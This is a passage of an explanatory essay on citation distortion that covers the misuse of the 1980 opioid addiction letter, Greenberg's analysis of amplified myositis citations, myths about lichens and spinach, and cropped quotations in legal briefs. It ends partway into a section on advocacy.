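In January 1980 *The New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter titled "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics". Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, of a drug-safety programme at Boston University Medical Center, had counted cases of addiction in hospital records. Authors and drug companies later cited the letter as evidence that doctors could safely prescribe opioids, the class of painkillers that includes morphine and oxycodone, for long-term pain at home. The letter contains no evidence about that. Most of the people who misused it left out who the patients were and where doctors had treated them, without inventing a source or altering a quotation.

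### What the letter reported

Jick wanted to know how often hospital patients became addicted to their painkillers, according to The Cullman Times' *How the opioid crisis traces back to a five-sentence scholarly letter* (2017). He and Porter, a graduate student, examined the files of 39,946 hospitalised medical patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found "only four cases of reasonably well documented addiction" in patients with no history of it, and considered the addiction major in one case. Two cases involved meperidine, one Percodan and one hydromorphone. They concluded that addiction was rare "in medical patients with no history of addiction", despite the widespread use of narcotics in hospitals.

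Four cases among 11,882 patients is about one in 3,000, or 0.03%. This only approximates the rate for patients with no history of addiction, because Porter and Jick did not state how many of the 11,882 had such a history.

The letter also leaves out most of the information needed to apply the figure to other patients. *Bad Footnotes Can Be Deadly* (Slate, 2017) points out that it does not define addiction. It also gives no doses or lengths of treatment, and the word "pain" does not appear in it. Hospital staff control each dose, so an inpatient has little chance to take more than the doctor ordered or to continue after the pain has gone. Jick told the Associated Press, in an interview reported by CBS News, that the letter was about short-term opioid use in hospital and had no bearing on long-term use elsewhere.

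The figure may be too low even for inpatients. David Juurlink, a drug-safety researcher at the University of Toronto, told the agency that hospital databases were very limited in 1980. There could have been more cases than the files recorded, or cases that doctors discovered only after patients went home.

Later accounts of how the letter misled people often garble its numbers, so it is safest to take them from the letter itself. CBS News reported that nearly 40,000 patients received the drugs, but about 28,000 of them received none. A *Los Angeles Times* story excerpted in California Healthline's *How One Letter To The Editor Helped Shape The Course* gives 11,822 patients instead of 11,882. The transcription in Business Insider's *This one-paragraph letter may have launched the opioid epidemic* changes "no history of addiction" to "a history of addiction" in the sentence about the four cases.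 A medical review, *The opioid epidemic*, states that the four patients had well-documented addiction "after leaving the hospital", although Porter and Jick reported no follow-up after discharge.

### How later authors used it

Leung, Macdonald, Juurlink and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, looked for every citation of the letter up to 30 March 2017 and found 608. Two reviewers independently assessed how each citing article portrayed the letter's conclusions, as in studies of quotation errors. Of these articles, 439 (72.2%) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the patients it described were in hospital.

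Neither percentage is an error rate. An author could accurately cite the letter as evidence that addiction was rare among inpatients, and an author who cited it as an example of weak evidence might have no reason to mention that the patients were hospitalized. But the two groups add up to 930, which is 322 more than the number of articles, so at least 322 articles (53%) both cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare and did not mention that the patients were hospitalized. The number could be as high as 439.

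The researchers also checked whether so many citations were unusual for a letter by looking at the other stand-alone letters in the same issue of the journal and in the four issues on either side of it. Those 11 letters had a median of 11 citations. The comparison group is small, but the difference is very large.

Citations of the letter rose sharply after Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a long-acting form of oxycodone, in 1996. They more than doubled that year, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*. Favourable citations have since become much less common.

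Some authors misreported the letter badly. One wrote in 1998, "This pain population with no abuse history is literally at no risk for addiction." Porter and Jick had reported four cases of addiction in patients with no such history. In 1994 another assumed the patients had cancer, which the letter does not mention.

### How the claim lost its limits

The letter's own title was the first to omit qualifications from Porter and Jick's conclusion. It leaves out that the patients were in hospital and had no previous addiction, so anyone who read only the title saw a broader claim.

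According to The Cullman Times' summary of *Dreamland* (2015), by the journalist Sam Quinones, the letter attracted little notice until 1986, when a paper in the journal *Pain* cited it. That paper described 38 patients and called opioids "safe, salutary and more humane" for treating back pain and spinal injuries, as quoted in BuzzFeed News' *How 2 Science Papers From The ‘80s Helped Spark The Opioid Crisis*. The letter had become part of an argument about long-term pain. Other scholars began to repeat the letter's findings, often without mentioning that doctors had given the drugs only in hospital.

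In 1990 an expert report from the World Health Organization cited the letter as "Addiction Rate in Patients Treated with Narcotics", misprinting "Rare" as "Rate". The anthropologist Ole Bjørn Rekdal told Slate that "rate" made the letter sound more like a research article because it suggests a precise scientific calculation. The misprint later appeared in scientific papers, textbooks and patient websites. As with the misprinted physics references, the shared error suggests that writers copied the citation from earlier works.

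Also in 1990, *Scientific American* called the paragraph "an extensive study", which hid the fact that it was a letter. In 2001 *Time* told the general public that this count from hospital files was "a landmark study" showing that fears of addiction were "basically unwarranted".

By then Purdue was using the letter to sell OxyContin. Its promotional material for doctors put the risk of addiction at "less than 1 percent" as early as 1997, ProMarket reports, and the company trained its sales representatives to repeat the figure. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* traces the claim to two sources, the letter and a study by Perry and Heidrich that found no addiction among 10,000 burn patients. Purdue applied the figure to pain patients in general, so doctors who heard it could not tell that it came partly from hospital inpatients.

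Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024), in *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, searched documents that opioid companies had disclosed in lawsuits. One was a template letter that Purdue gave its sales force for replying to doctors worried about addiction. It cited Porter and Jick and misdescribed how long their patients had taken opioids. Porter and Jick had not reported a length of treatment, so Purdue had added a detail as well as leaving out the limits of their evidence. An application to the US drug regulator for a different opioid listed Porter and Jick's letter as a reference but never discussed it.

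This is the order in which the versions appeared, but apart from the misprint there is little evidence of who copied from whom. Checking was also harder then, because until 2010 the journal's website had nothing from before 1993 and anyone who wanted to read the letter needed a library with the printed issue. Easy access has not ended the confusion. *Opioid Consumption After Upper Extremity Surgery*, a more recent review, mentions the hospital but still calls the letter a "study".

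### Did the letter help cause the opioid crisis?

Leung and colleagues wrote that they "believe" the pattern of citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' concerns about addiction during long-term treatment. Some news reports dropped this hedge. CBS News stated as fact that the letter "helped seed a nationwide epidemic". WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* credited the researchers with finding that misrepresentations of the letter led to a dramatic increase in prescribing, which is more than they claimed.

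Some evidence supports their belief. Many doctors had avoided opioids because they feared addiction, and the letter offered reassurance from a prestigious journal. Purdue's template shows that the company wanted its sales staff to use the letter to reassure doctors. In 2007 OxyContin's manufacturer and three executives pleaded guilty to charges that they had misled regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. Juurlink called the letter "the key bit of literature" that helped manufacturers persuade ordinary doctors.

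The rise in citations after 1995 is weaker evidence of the letter's influence than it looks, because the campaign to sell opioids may have made the letter famous. Andrew Kolodny of Brandeis University told BuzzFeed News that nobody would have paid attention to the letter or the 1986 paper without the push to change prescribing, though he still considered them important as "fake evidence" for that push. But without the letter, Purdue's sales staff could still have misused other evidence, such as that from the burn patients.

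Medical opinion was changing for other reasons too. *At a Crossroads* describes how many people in medicine argued in the 1980s and 1990s that doctors were undertreating pain. In 1995 the American Pain Society launched a campaign to make pain the "fifth vital sign", alongside signs such as pulse and temperature. In 1996 it and another medical society endorsed opioids for chronic pain not caused by cancer. Many states then removed penalties for long-term and high-dose prescribing, according to *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle*. *A comparison of educational events for physicians and nurses in Australia* reports that Purdue held more than 40 national conferences and sponsored over 20,000 educational programmes.

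Other opioids also contributed to later deaths. *Retail chain pharmacy opioid dispensing practices from 1997 to 2020* describes a rise in heroin use from 2010 and in synthetic opioids such as fentanyl from 2013. Prescription opioids accounted for 263,000 of the 564,000 opioid overdose deaths between 1999 and 2020. But many people who used illicit drugs had first become addicted to prescribed ones, so the early prescribing may have contributed to some of the other deaths too.

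Even the effect of OxyContin is in dispute. The economists Alpert, Evans, Lieber and Powell estimated that its introduction explains 79% of the rise in the overdose death rate since 1996. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined* argues that their evidence shows little about OxyContin's role. It also says that OxyContin's marketing probably accounts for some of the deaths, but only as part of a broad increase in all prescription opioids between 1991 and 2012.

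Economists studying OxyContin can compare states that required doctors to use triplicate forms when prescribing strong opioids with states that didn't. Purdue's own research suggested that the forms discouraged doctors from prescribing these drugs, according to *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis*. No similar comparison is available for the letter, since doctors in every state could read it or hear about it.

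Citation counts can't fill that gap. They record what articles cite, and most doctors who prescribe opioids did not write those articles. A doctor might have heard the 1% figure from a sales representative without ever seeing the letter cited. A citation in an article that hardly anyone read also counts the same as one in an influential guideline. Stronger evidence would come from comparing prescriptions by doctors who had heard the claim with those by similar doctors who had not. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not estimate any link with prescribing either.

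In *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, Becker and Fiellin (2017) thought it unlikely that the letter "in isolation" had a profound effect on clinical care. That seems right. The documents show that Purdue used the letter to reassure doctors, and it probably reassured some of them, but nobody has measured how many prescriptions resulted.

### What Jick and the journal did

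Jick seems to have been unaware for some time of how others were using his letter. He told Quinones that it was near the bottom of a long list of his studies, but still useful because there was nothing else like it on hospital patients. By 2017 he was less willing to defend it. He told the Associated Press that he was "essentially mortified" at how drug companies had used it, and in the interview carried by WNYC he said he would never have published it if he had known what would happen. No drug company had contacted him about it. He had testified for the government in a lawsuit over the marketing of painkillers.

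When the journal published Leung and colleagues' analysis, it added an editor's note to the 1980 letter, a step Becker and Fiellin called unprecedented. The note warns readers, "for reasons of public health", that many authors have uncritically used the letter to argue that opioid therapy seldom leads to addiction. It does not correct the letter's numbers. Readers who copy the reference from another article instead of opening the letter online will not see the warning.

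### Running the checks on the letter

The letter passes the first checks. It exists, on page 123 of volume 302 of the journal, and the sentences that people quote from it are genuine. The context of its conclusion is only four more sentences, and none of them contradicts it. A hurried checker who asked only whether Porter and Jick had found addiction to be rare would also accept the citation.

Suppose an article cites the letter to support the claim that fewer than 1% of people who take opioids for chronic pain become addicted. A reader can spot the misuse by comparing the patients and treatment in the letter with those in the claim.

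| | The article's claim | Porter and Jick's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | People with chronic pain | Medical patients, with no reason given for the drugs |
| Previous addiction | No restriction | None in the four cases counted |
| Setting | Mostly at home | In hospital |
| Treatment | Months or years | At least one narcotic preparation |
| Outcome | Addiction at any time | "Reasonably well documented" addiction in the programme's files |

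The letter does not match the claim on any of the five points. A reader with no medical training can check this in a few minutes, because the letter is only 101 words long. The comparison does not show how often people with chronic pain become addicted. A reader would have to learn that from studies that followed such patients.

An AI system could cite the letter for the same claim, with a working link and the exact title. The title alone might persuade a person or a language model that the letter supports the claim. An evaluator who uses a model to check the citation could ask it to fill in both columns of a table like this one before it gives a verdict. The evaluator could then compare the second column with the letter.

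## Following a chain of citations back to the data

Anyone who doubted the opioid claim could check it by reading one short letter. Often, though, the cited article has no data on the claim and cites a second article, which may cite a third. A reader who stops at the first article learns that another author believed the claim, but not what evidence there was for it.

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, followed every such chain for one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists believed that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in injuring the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. At least 200 articles had presented this as likely or established, and the belief was shaping research and treatment trials.

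### Mapping one claim

Greenberg began with 766 English-language papers in PubMed that might discuss muscle disease together with beta amyloid or the molecules the body makes it from. He found 242 that addressed whether these molecules were abnormally present in the muscle fibres of patients with the disease. From these papers he copied every statement on the question and all 675 citations given for those statements.

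He then sorted the papers by content. Some had primary data, meaning experiments on patients' muscle that tested the claim. Others were reviews, or reported experiments on animals or cell cultures. He also classified each citation by how the citing sentence treated the claim, and counted 636 as supportive, 18 as neutral and 21 as critical. A colleague checked the copied text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data.

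Finally, he ranked the papers with a method similar to the ones search engines use to find authoritative web pages. The ten highest-ranked papers all supported the claim, but only four reported tests of it in patients' muscle. Five described animal or cell experiments, and one was a review.

### Four papers that authors cited and six that they passed over

The four authoritative papers with primary data came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. None included a count of affected muscle fibres. The chemicals used to detect beta amyloid also could not reliably distinguish it from the larger protein that the body cuts to make it.

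Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more came from the laboratory behind the four authoritative papers, which had found two of the three molecules in regenerating muscle fibres in every other disease it used for comparison. The molecules might therefore have been a sign of regeneration and not specific to inclusion body myositis.

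These ten papers received 214 citations. The four supportive papers got 94% of them and the six critical papers got 6%, about 13. The laboratory's researchers never cited one of their own unfavourable papers, although they made 104 citations to other papers with primary data.

An omission like that can be unintentional. In the 2019 lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, the speaker recalls regularly citing three twin studies that agreed about the genetics of children's language problems. For a year or two, she gave talks that left out a fourth study with very different results. She knew the study well and had worked with its authors, but noticed the omission only when she checked the literature for a review.

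Greenberg suggests two other reasons why the critical papers were overlooked. Researchers who fail to find something have little more to write about it, so they seldom cite the result again. The belief may also have been an information cascade, in which people follow the prevailing view because they see an advantage in doing so, regardless of what they know themselves. Later authors may not have known about the critical data, since no review presented them as evidence against the claim.

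The animal and cell experiments made the problem worse. Researchers who overproduced the precursor protein in mice, for example, had to show that this resembled the human disease. In 17 such papers, 31 of the 32 citations to primary data went to the four supportive papers. Other authors then cited some of these experiments as evidence for the claim about patients, although the researchers had assumed that claim was true.

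### How a few papers produce thousands of chains

Fewer than a third of the 675 citations went to the ten papers with primary data. Greenberg uses the term "amplification" for the growth of support for a claim through citations to papers that have no data on it. He measured it by counting citation paths, which are chains of papers in which each cites the next.

Suppose a review cites four papers with data, and ten later papers cite the review. That makes 14 citations. A reader can start from any of the ten later papers, go through the review and end at any of the four data papers, which gives 10 × 4 = 40 two-step chains. Now suppose a second review cites all ten later papers, and ten more papers cite the second review. This adds only 20 citations, but it creates 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 four-step chains, all ending at the same four data papers.

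The same thing happened on a larger scale in the myositis literature. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive chains grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had only 28 chains. One review lay on 63% of all chains, and four reviews by the same research group lay on 95%, compared with 8% for four papers picked at random.

A chain is only a route that a reader could take, so the number of chains does not measure how much evidence there was, how many people read the papers or how many they persuaded. One new article that cites a well-connected review can add thousands of chains even if nobody reads the article. The split between 94% and 6% is more useful than the 220,553 figure for judging how one-sidedly authors treated the data.

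### How the claim changed along the way

Some authors cited an unfavourable paper as if it were favourable, which Greenberg calls citation diversion. One laboratory had found neither beta amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and only in a "few fibres" in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation of the claim. Over the next ten years, those three citations led to 7,848 supportive chains, less than 4% of the total. Greenberg concedes that whether the findings confirmed the claim is "perhaps open to interpretation", but at the least, the later authors exaggerated them.

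In other cases, citation alone turned a hypothesis into a fact, which Greenberg calls citation transmutation. One narrower claim was that beta amyloid accumulates before the other abnormalities in the muscle appear, which would make it a more plausible cause of the disease. One of the original papers had suggested only that the deposits "may represent early changes". A later author cited it to support the statement that the deposits appear before the fibres develop vacuoles, the small cavities typical of the disease.

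He found 37 citations for this narrower claim about timing. Nine of them (24%) were dead ends, meaning the cited paper did not mention the order of events. An author who copied one of these citations without opening the paper could not have noticed the problem.

Some authors also cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers. An abstract is a short summary, usually with too little detail to judge the methods. Greenberg found 17 such citations in seven papers. He calls the practice a "back door" because it lets a claim into the literature without anyone publishing the methods and data behind it.

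The same distortions appeared in grant applications. Greenberg requested 27 proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency released nine. Eight of them contained citation bias or invention, his word for presenting claims as facts by citing papers that do not establish them. Of their 23 citations to primary data, 20 were to supportive papers, two presented an unfavourable paper as support, and one acknowledged critical findings. One applicant stated as fact that the protein accumulates early and said this justified "our focused investigation" of it. In the cited papers, early accumulation was a hypothesis or a likelihood.

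These nine proposals appeared to be the most relevant to the claim, so they do not show how common such distortions are in grant applications generally. All nine also won funding, and without rejected proposals for comparison, nobody can tell whether the one-sided citations helped.

### A simulated literature without the bias

Greenberg also simulated a literature in which authors had not ignored the critical papers. He changed every supportive statement in the network so that it also acknowledged the comparable critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked as authorities alongside the supportive ones. He concluded that belief and disbelief in the claim would have been balanced without the bias.

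The result is partly built into the method, because the ranking depends on citations and he had added citations to the critical papers. It shows that the omissions were enough to explain why those papers had no authority, but not what specialists would have believed if they had read them. Equal authority might not have been the right outcome either, since three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories and all four supportive ones came from the same place.

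Greenberg studied how people came to believe the claim. He did no experiments on whether it was true, and a true claim can be cited carelessly. His grading also depended on how he read other people's sentences, and the laboratory he criticised might read some of them differently. He did show that the apparent agreement of more than 200 articles was weak evidence, because so many of them relied on the same few papers.

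### Dead ends in surgery and climate science

Treasure (2014), in *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, describes a similar analysis of research on an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Treasure and his colleagues examined the reference lists of 51 studies that had followed patients after the operation. The only study that compared patients with and without the operation, published in 1980 by a group led by Åberg, questioned whether surgery improved survival. That study received two citations, while a 1944 lecture on progress in chest surgery that included a single case report received 14.

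The lecture's title gives no hint of the case report, so a literature search would not have turned it up. Treasure concludes that authors must have passed the reference from one to another. He had publicly questioned the operation since 2007, so he was not a neutral observer, but anyone with the 51 reference lists can check the counts.

A chain can also end at a source that does not exist. In 2005 the botanist David Bellamy wrote to *New Scientist* that 555 of 625 monitored glaciers were growing. According to Science Norway's *Junk science and urban legends in academic journals*, he had taken the claim from a website run by the political activist Lyndon LaRouche. The website said that 55% of the glaciers were advancing and credited a nonexistent article in *Science*. Bellamy apparently missed the shift key while typing "55%" and wrote "555" instead, which raised the share to 89%.

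### Critiques that later authors cited as support

Publishing a correction may not stop people repeating a claim, because they can cite the correction as evidence for the claim. Letrud and Hernes (2019) tested this in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, using critiques of the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. The idea comes from studies at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant in the 1920s and 1930s, where workers supposedly became more productive whether the lighting got brighter or dimmer.

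Letrud and Hernes chose three widely cited critiques. Franke and Kaul reanalysed the data from the plant and repeated earlier criticisms of the effect. Jones found "slender or no evidence" of the effect in the data. Wickström and Bendix argued that the original studies did not adequately demonstrate the effect and that the term had become too vague to be useful. Letrud and Hernes then read the peer-reviewed articles that cited each critique and recorded each article's position on the effect.

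| Critique | Citing articles | Rejected the effect | Neutral | Affirmed the effect | Cited the critique as affirming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul, 1978 | 277 | 17 | 63 | 197 | 189 |
| Jones, 1992 | 140 | 18 | 19 | 103 | 60 |
| Wickström and Bendix, 2000 | 196 | 5 | 23 | 168 | 155 |
| Total | 613 | 40 | 105 | 468 | 404 |

Nearly twelve articles affirmed the effect for every one that rejected it. About two thirds of all the citing articles (the sum of the last column) presented a critique of the effect as support for it. Letrud and Hernes think the main reason is that authors had not read the critique or had not understood it.

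Many of these citations were brief. An author would explain how a study had avoided the Hawthorne effect and cite one of the critiques, perhaps because "Hawthorne" was in its title. Letrud and Hernes counted this as affirming the effect because it treats the effect as real. They also counted a few authors who described the critique correctly but then allowed for the effect in their own work. Including them seems a little harsh, since a careful researcher might take precautions against an effect whose existence is disputed.

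The counts also leave out readers whom a critique convinced. Someone who no longer believes in the Hawthorne effect has little reason to mention it in an article about something else. Letrud and Hernes acknowledge that these readers may be the majority. They also suggest that the critiques may have increased the number of articles affirming the effect, but their study can't establish this, because an author who needed a reference for the effect and had never seen the critiques would probably have cited something else.

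### The spinach story and its corrections

For years people have attributed spinach's reputation as a good source of iron to a misplaced decimal point. In the Christmas 1981 *British Medical Journal*, the cancer researcher Terence Hamblin wrote that scientists in the 1890s had overstated the iron in spinach tenfold and that German chemists had discovered the mistake in the 1930s. He gave no references. Other authors repeated the story as a warning about careless science.

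The criminologist Mike Sutton looked for the original decimal error but could not find it, and Hamblin, when asked, could not remember where he had read about it. In *Spinach Iron and Popeye* (2010), Sutton used the story to argue that authors should support every factual assertion with a citation. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014) describes how Ole Bjørn Rekdal, the anthropologist who noticed the misprint in citations of the opioid letter, then wrote about the spinach story as an "academic urban legend". The citations did not lead to any 1930s study that corrected one from the 1890s, and the names of the German chemists changed from one version to the next.

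In his correction, Sutton concluded that Hamblin had invented the story, but he later found that a writer named Bender had told it in 1972 and 1977. Mielewczik and Moll (2016), in *Spinach in Blunderland*, searched German and French sources that Sutton had not covered. The earliest analysis of iron in spinach that they found was a small table from 1846, and an encyclopaedia was already calling spinach rich in iron in 1852. Science Norway's article about Rekdal's work, which criticises careless use of sources, nevertheless traces the belief to a German analysis from the 1890s.

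A table in *Dietetic Notes* (1908) gives spinach 40 milligrams of iron per 100 grams, the highest figure on the list, but according to a note above the table, the figures are for dried food. Fresh spinach is about 90% water, so a reader who missed the note would overstate its iron content about tenfold, as a misplaced decimal point would. The table does not prove that anyone made this mistake. Mielewczik and Moll list confusion between dried and fresh weight as one of three common versions of the legend, and describe the real history as a longer series of errors by scientists and journalists.

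Even Popeye's part in the story is doubtful. In a comic strip that Sutton found, the sailor recommends spinach for its vitamin A.

### Papers that journals have withdrawn

A journal retracts a paper when its editors decide that readers should no longer rely on it, for example because of fraud or a serious mistake. A retraction is a much clearer signal than a critique, but it does not end the paper's influence. *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique* cites several studies in biomedicine and one in psychology that found authors kept citing retracted papers favourably.

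Some citations of a retracted paper are legitimate, for example in an article about fraud. The harmful ones present its findings as sound. Researchers can easily do this by accident, because the retraction notice is on the publisher's page and they may be working from an old download or another paper's reference list. A review written before the retraction will still describe the findings as they were first published.

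An AI system could make the same mistake. If it retrieves the old review, or a copy of the paper without the notice, it can accurately report findings that the journal has withdrawn. A checker should therefore look up each important paper, including those at the end of the chain, on the publisher's current page.

### How to follow a chain

The checker starts by writing down the claim exactly, including who or what it applies to and how certain the author is. The checker then opens the cited source and finds the sentence that makes the claim. If the source reports original observations, it should describe how they were made, and the chain has reached data. If it cites another source for the claim, the checker notes any change in the wording and opens that source. This continues until the chain reaches data or a source that gives neither data nor a citation.

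*Scientific telephone* (Drotos, Larson and McMullin, 2024) describes a chain of citations that reached no data for the claim that lichens dominate 8% of the Earth's land. Many articles cite a 1995 letter in *BioScience* by Vernon Ahmadjian, a leading lichen researcher, who credited the number to Douglas Larson. Larson had used it in the introduction to a 1987 conference article without a citation or data, so a reader could stop there and conclude that the number could not be traced any further.

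Larson, who co-wrote *Scientific telephone*, says he heard the number as a graduate student in 1974, in a seminar given by Ahmadjian. So when Ahmadjian cited it twenty-one years later, he was citing his own remark without realising it. This account depends on Larson's memory, but the verdict on the number doesn't, because neither man published any evidence for it.

Drotos and colleagues found the figure in 76 academic articles. At least 18 applied it to something other than dominance, often the area lichens cover or their diversity, and 17 changed the number to between 6% and 10%. At least 12 stated it as a certainty. A checker can take these changes as a clue that the figure was copied, since researchers who had measured something themselves would have had no reason to repeat a vague estimate and then alter it.

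After following the chains to their ends, the checker should count independent data sets rather than papers. The lichen claim has 76 articles and no data. The myositis claim had four main supporting papers, but two probably shared most of their data, which leaves about three data sets, all from one laboratory. Overlapping authors, the same hospital, the same dates and identical numbers of patients are signs that two papers may describe the same data.

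Even independent data sets can share a weakness that more studies of the same kind would not fix. The 51 studies of lung surgery followed different groups of patients, but such studies cannot show how long similar patients would have lived without the operation. In Treasure's example, surgeons choose 100 patients out of 1,000 and happen to include the 50 who would have lived longest anyway. Half of those who have surgery will then survive even if the operation does nothing.

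Software might eventually take over some of this work. *Micropublications* proposes a format in which authors cite a specific claim and not just a whole paper, so a program could follow the claim back to the data and methods behind it. Authors would still have to describe their sources accurately, because a program could follow a diverted citation just as easily.

An AI system's answer may cite five web pages that all take their figure from one study. The system can also lengthen the chain itself, as in the deep research systems Hirsch and colleagues examined, where one agent writes from another's summary. An evaluator can ask the system which study produced the figure and how the researchers measured it, then open that study. If the system offers only another page that repeats the figure, the evaluator still hasn't seen the evidence.

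A serious limit of following citations backwards is that it leads only to papers somebody chose to cite. A reader who started from the reviews in Greenberg's network would mostly have reached the supportive data. Three papers cited one of the unfavourable studies, but they described it as confirmation of the claim. To find the other unfavourable studies, the reader would probably have had to search directly for research on the disease.

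## Misstated holdings and overruled cases in legal briefs

American courts follow precedent: a higher court's ruling on a point of law binds the courts below it in later cases. Citing the right case can therefore win an argument, and a lawyer can win unfairly by misdescribing one. But the other side usually has a lawyer who can read the same case, and the judge can punish whoever misdescribed it. Scholars seldom face either risk. Briefs, the written arguments that lawyers file, are therefore a useful test of how well people check citations when they have strong reasons to.

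### How a true quotation can misstate a ruling

Only the holding in a judge's opinion binds later courts. The holding is the ruling on a point of law that the court needed to decide the case. Lawyers call anything else the judge wrote about the law dictum.

Suppose a tenant's dog bites a postman, who sues the landlord. The court decides that the landlord need not pay because he did not know about the dog. The judge adds, "A landlord who knew that a dog was dangerous would be liable." A lawyer who later writes that the court held this misstates the holding, even though the quotation is accurate and nothing in the surrounding text contradicts it. The court did not have to decide whether such a landlord would be liable, so a later judge can reject the sentence. The lawyer could fairly quote it as a remark. The boundary isn't always clear, and lawyers often argue about how much of its reasoning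 a court needed to reach its decision.

A quotation can also come from a dissent, in which a judge explains why the majority was wrong, or from a passage that summarises one side's argument before rejecting it. It may interpret a different statute, or come from a court whose decisions do not bind the court hearing the case. A program that only checks for an exact text match cannot detect these problems, so a checker needs to find out whose opinion the quotation comes from, what question the court had to answer, how it answered, and which facts it relied on.

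### What a government lawyer left out of two opinions

The Federal Circuit's *Precision Specialty Metals, Inc. v. U.S.* (2003) concerned the word "forthwith". A metals company was suing the government over a refund of import duties, and Mikki Graves Walser of the Justice Department was the government's lawyer. On 10 May 2000 the Court of International Trade refused her request for more time and ordered the government to respond "forthwith". She filed twelve days later. The court struck out the response as late and ruled for the company.

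Walser asked the court to reconsider. She argued that "forthwith" had no uniform definition and quoted a law dictionary entry that included the meaning "within a reasonable time under the circumstances of the case". She also quoted several judicial opinions, two of them incompletely.

| Opinion quoted | What Walser left out | What the cut did |
|---|---|---|
| *McAllister*, a federal appeals court decision from 1960 | The next sentence, which quoted the Supreme Court's *Dickerman* decision (1900) on the meaning of "forthwith" | It hid a Supreme Court statement against her |
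| Justice Thomas's dissent in *Henderson* (1996), on the Supreme Court never having defined "forthwith" | The words "as it is used in the SAA", a statute on admiralty cases | It turned a remark about one statute into a remark about the law in general |
| The same dissent | A citation of *Dickerman* | It removed the other pointer to that decision |

In *Dickerman* the Supreme Court had quoted a legal dictionary's statement that in procedural matters "forthwith" usually means "within twenty-four hours". The government was eleven days late by that measure. After the cuts, the motion suggested that the Supreme Court had left the question open.

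Walser still had an argument despite *Dickerman*, because "usually" allows exceptions and the Supreme Court was repeating a dictionary definition. She could have quoted the passage, explained why it should not apply to her, and let the judge decide, but she left it out and so decided the point herself.

The trial court at first believed she had meant to mislead it. After hearing her explanation, it declined to find bad faith, but it still reprimanded her because her brief "omitted directly relevant language from what was represented as precedential authority". The Federal Circuit affirmed the reprimand.

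Despite the misquotation, the U.S. Court of International Trade granted her client's motion in part that September in *Precision Specialty Metals, Inc. v. United States of America* (2000). But Wallach (2001), in *Precision Specialty Metals, Inc. v. United States*, later denied the government's own request for summary judgment.

### Judges who crop quotations too

*Responsible Advocacy and Responsible Opinions at the Federal Circuit* (Whipsnade and Loophole, 1995) discusses the court's treatment of lawyers. Two of the court's former law clerks wrote it under pseudonyms because they still practised before the court. They describe *Paulik v. Rizkalla* (1986), in which a lawyer quoted only part of a request for reconsideration, and the omission completely changed its meaning. The court called this a "blatant distortion of the record" and awarded the other side double costs.

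The same court made a similar cut that year. A patent is invalid for "anticipation" if a single earlier invention already had everything the patent claims, and the court's past decisions conflicted on whether near equivalents counted. In *Alco Standard v. Tennessee Valley Authority*, the trial judge had quoted a standard that looked for the elements of the device "or their equivalents". The Federal Circuit quoted the same sentence but replaced those three disputed words with an ellipsis, then said that the judge had applied essentially the same standard as its own.

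Whipsnade and Loophole also describe an opinion that cited four cases for a rule that, by their account, none of the cases stated or directly supported. They admit their sample is unrepresentative, so it can't establish how often judges do this. Their examples still show that a quotation in a court's opinion needs the same check as one in a brief. Judge Friedman, who wrote *Alco Standard*, later sat on the panel that affirmed Walser's reprimand.

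### What lawyers must certify and disclose

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that evidence supports its factual claims. The lawyer also certifies that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. A lawyer who sincerely believes the claims but made no inquiry does not meet this standard.

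The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, which most states have adopted in some form, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court or leaving one uncorrected. It also requires them to disclose "legal authority in the controlling jurisdiction" that they know to be "directly adverse" to their client, if the other side has not done so. Few scholars have a comparable duty to cite the best study against their own claim.

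The duty to disclose covers only binding law that the lawyer knows about. A lawyer need not volunteer a critical article or an unfavourable ruling from another state. A lawyer who avoids looking for unfavourable law may not violate Rule 3.3, but could still violate Rule 11.

In *Gonzalez-Servin v. Ford Motor Company* (2011), lawyers in two appeals about whether foreign courts should hear their cases did not address the appeals court's own recent decisions, which seemed to settle the question. Judge Richard Posner wrote that the lawyers could have argued that the precedents were wrong or did not apply, but could not ignore them. He compared them to an ostrich and printed a photograph of one with its head in the sand, next to a picture of a man in a suit in the same position.

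### When judges mistake advocacy for deception

A lawyer's job is to present one side, so a brief normally emphasises whatever helps the client. In *1-10 Industry Associates, LLC v. United States* (Clevenger, 2008), the Federal Circuit had to decide whether a true but incomplete statement went beyond acceptable advocacy.

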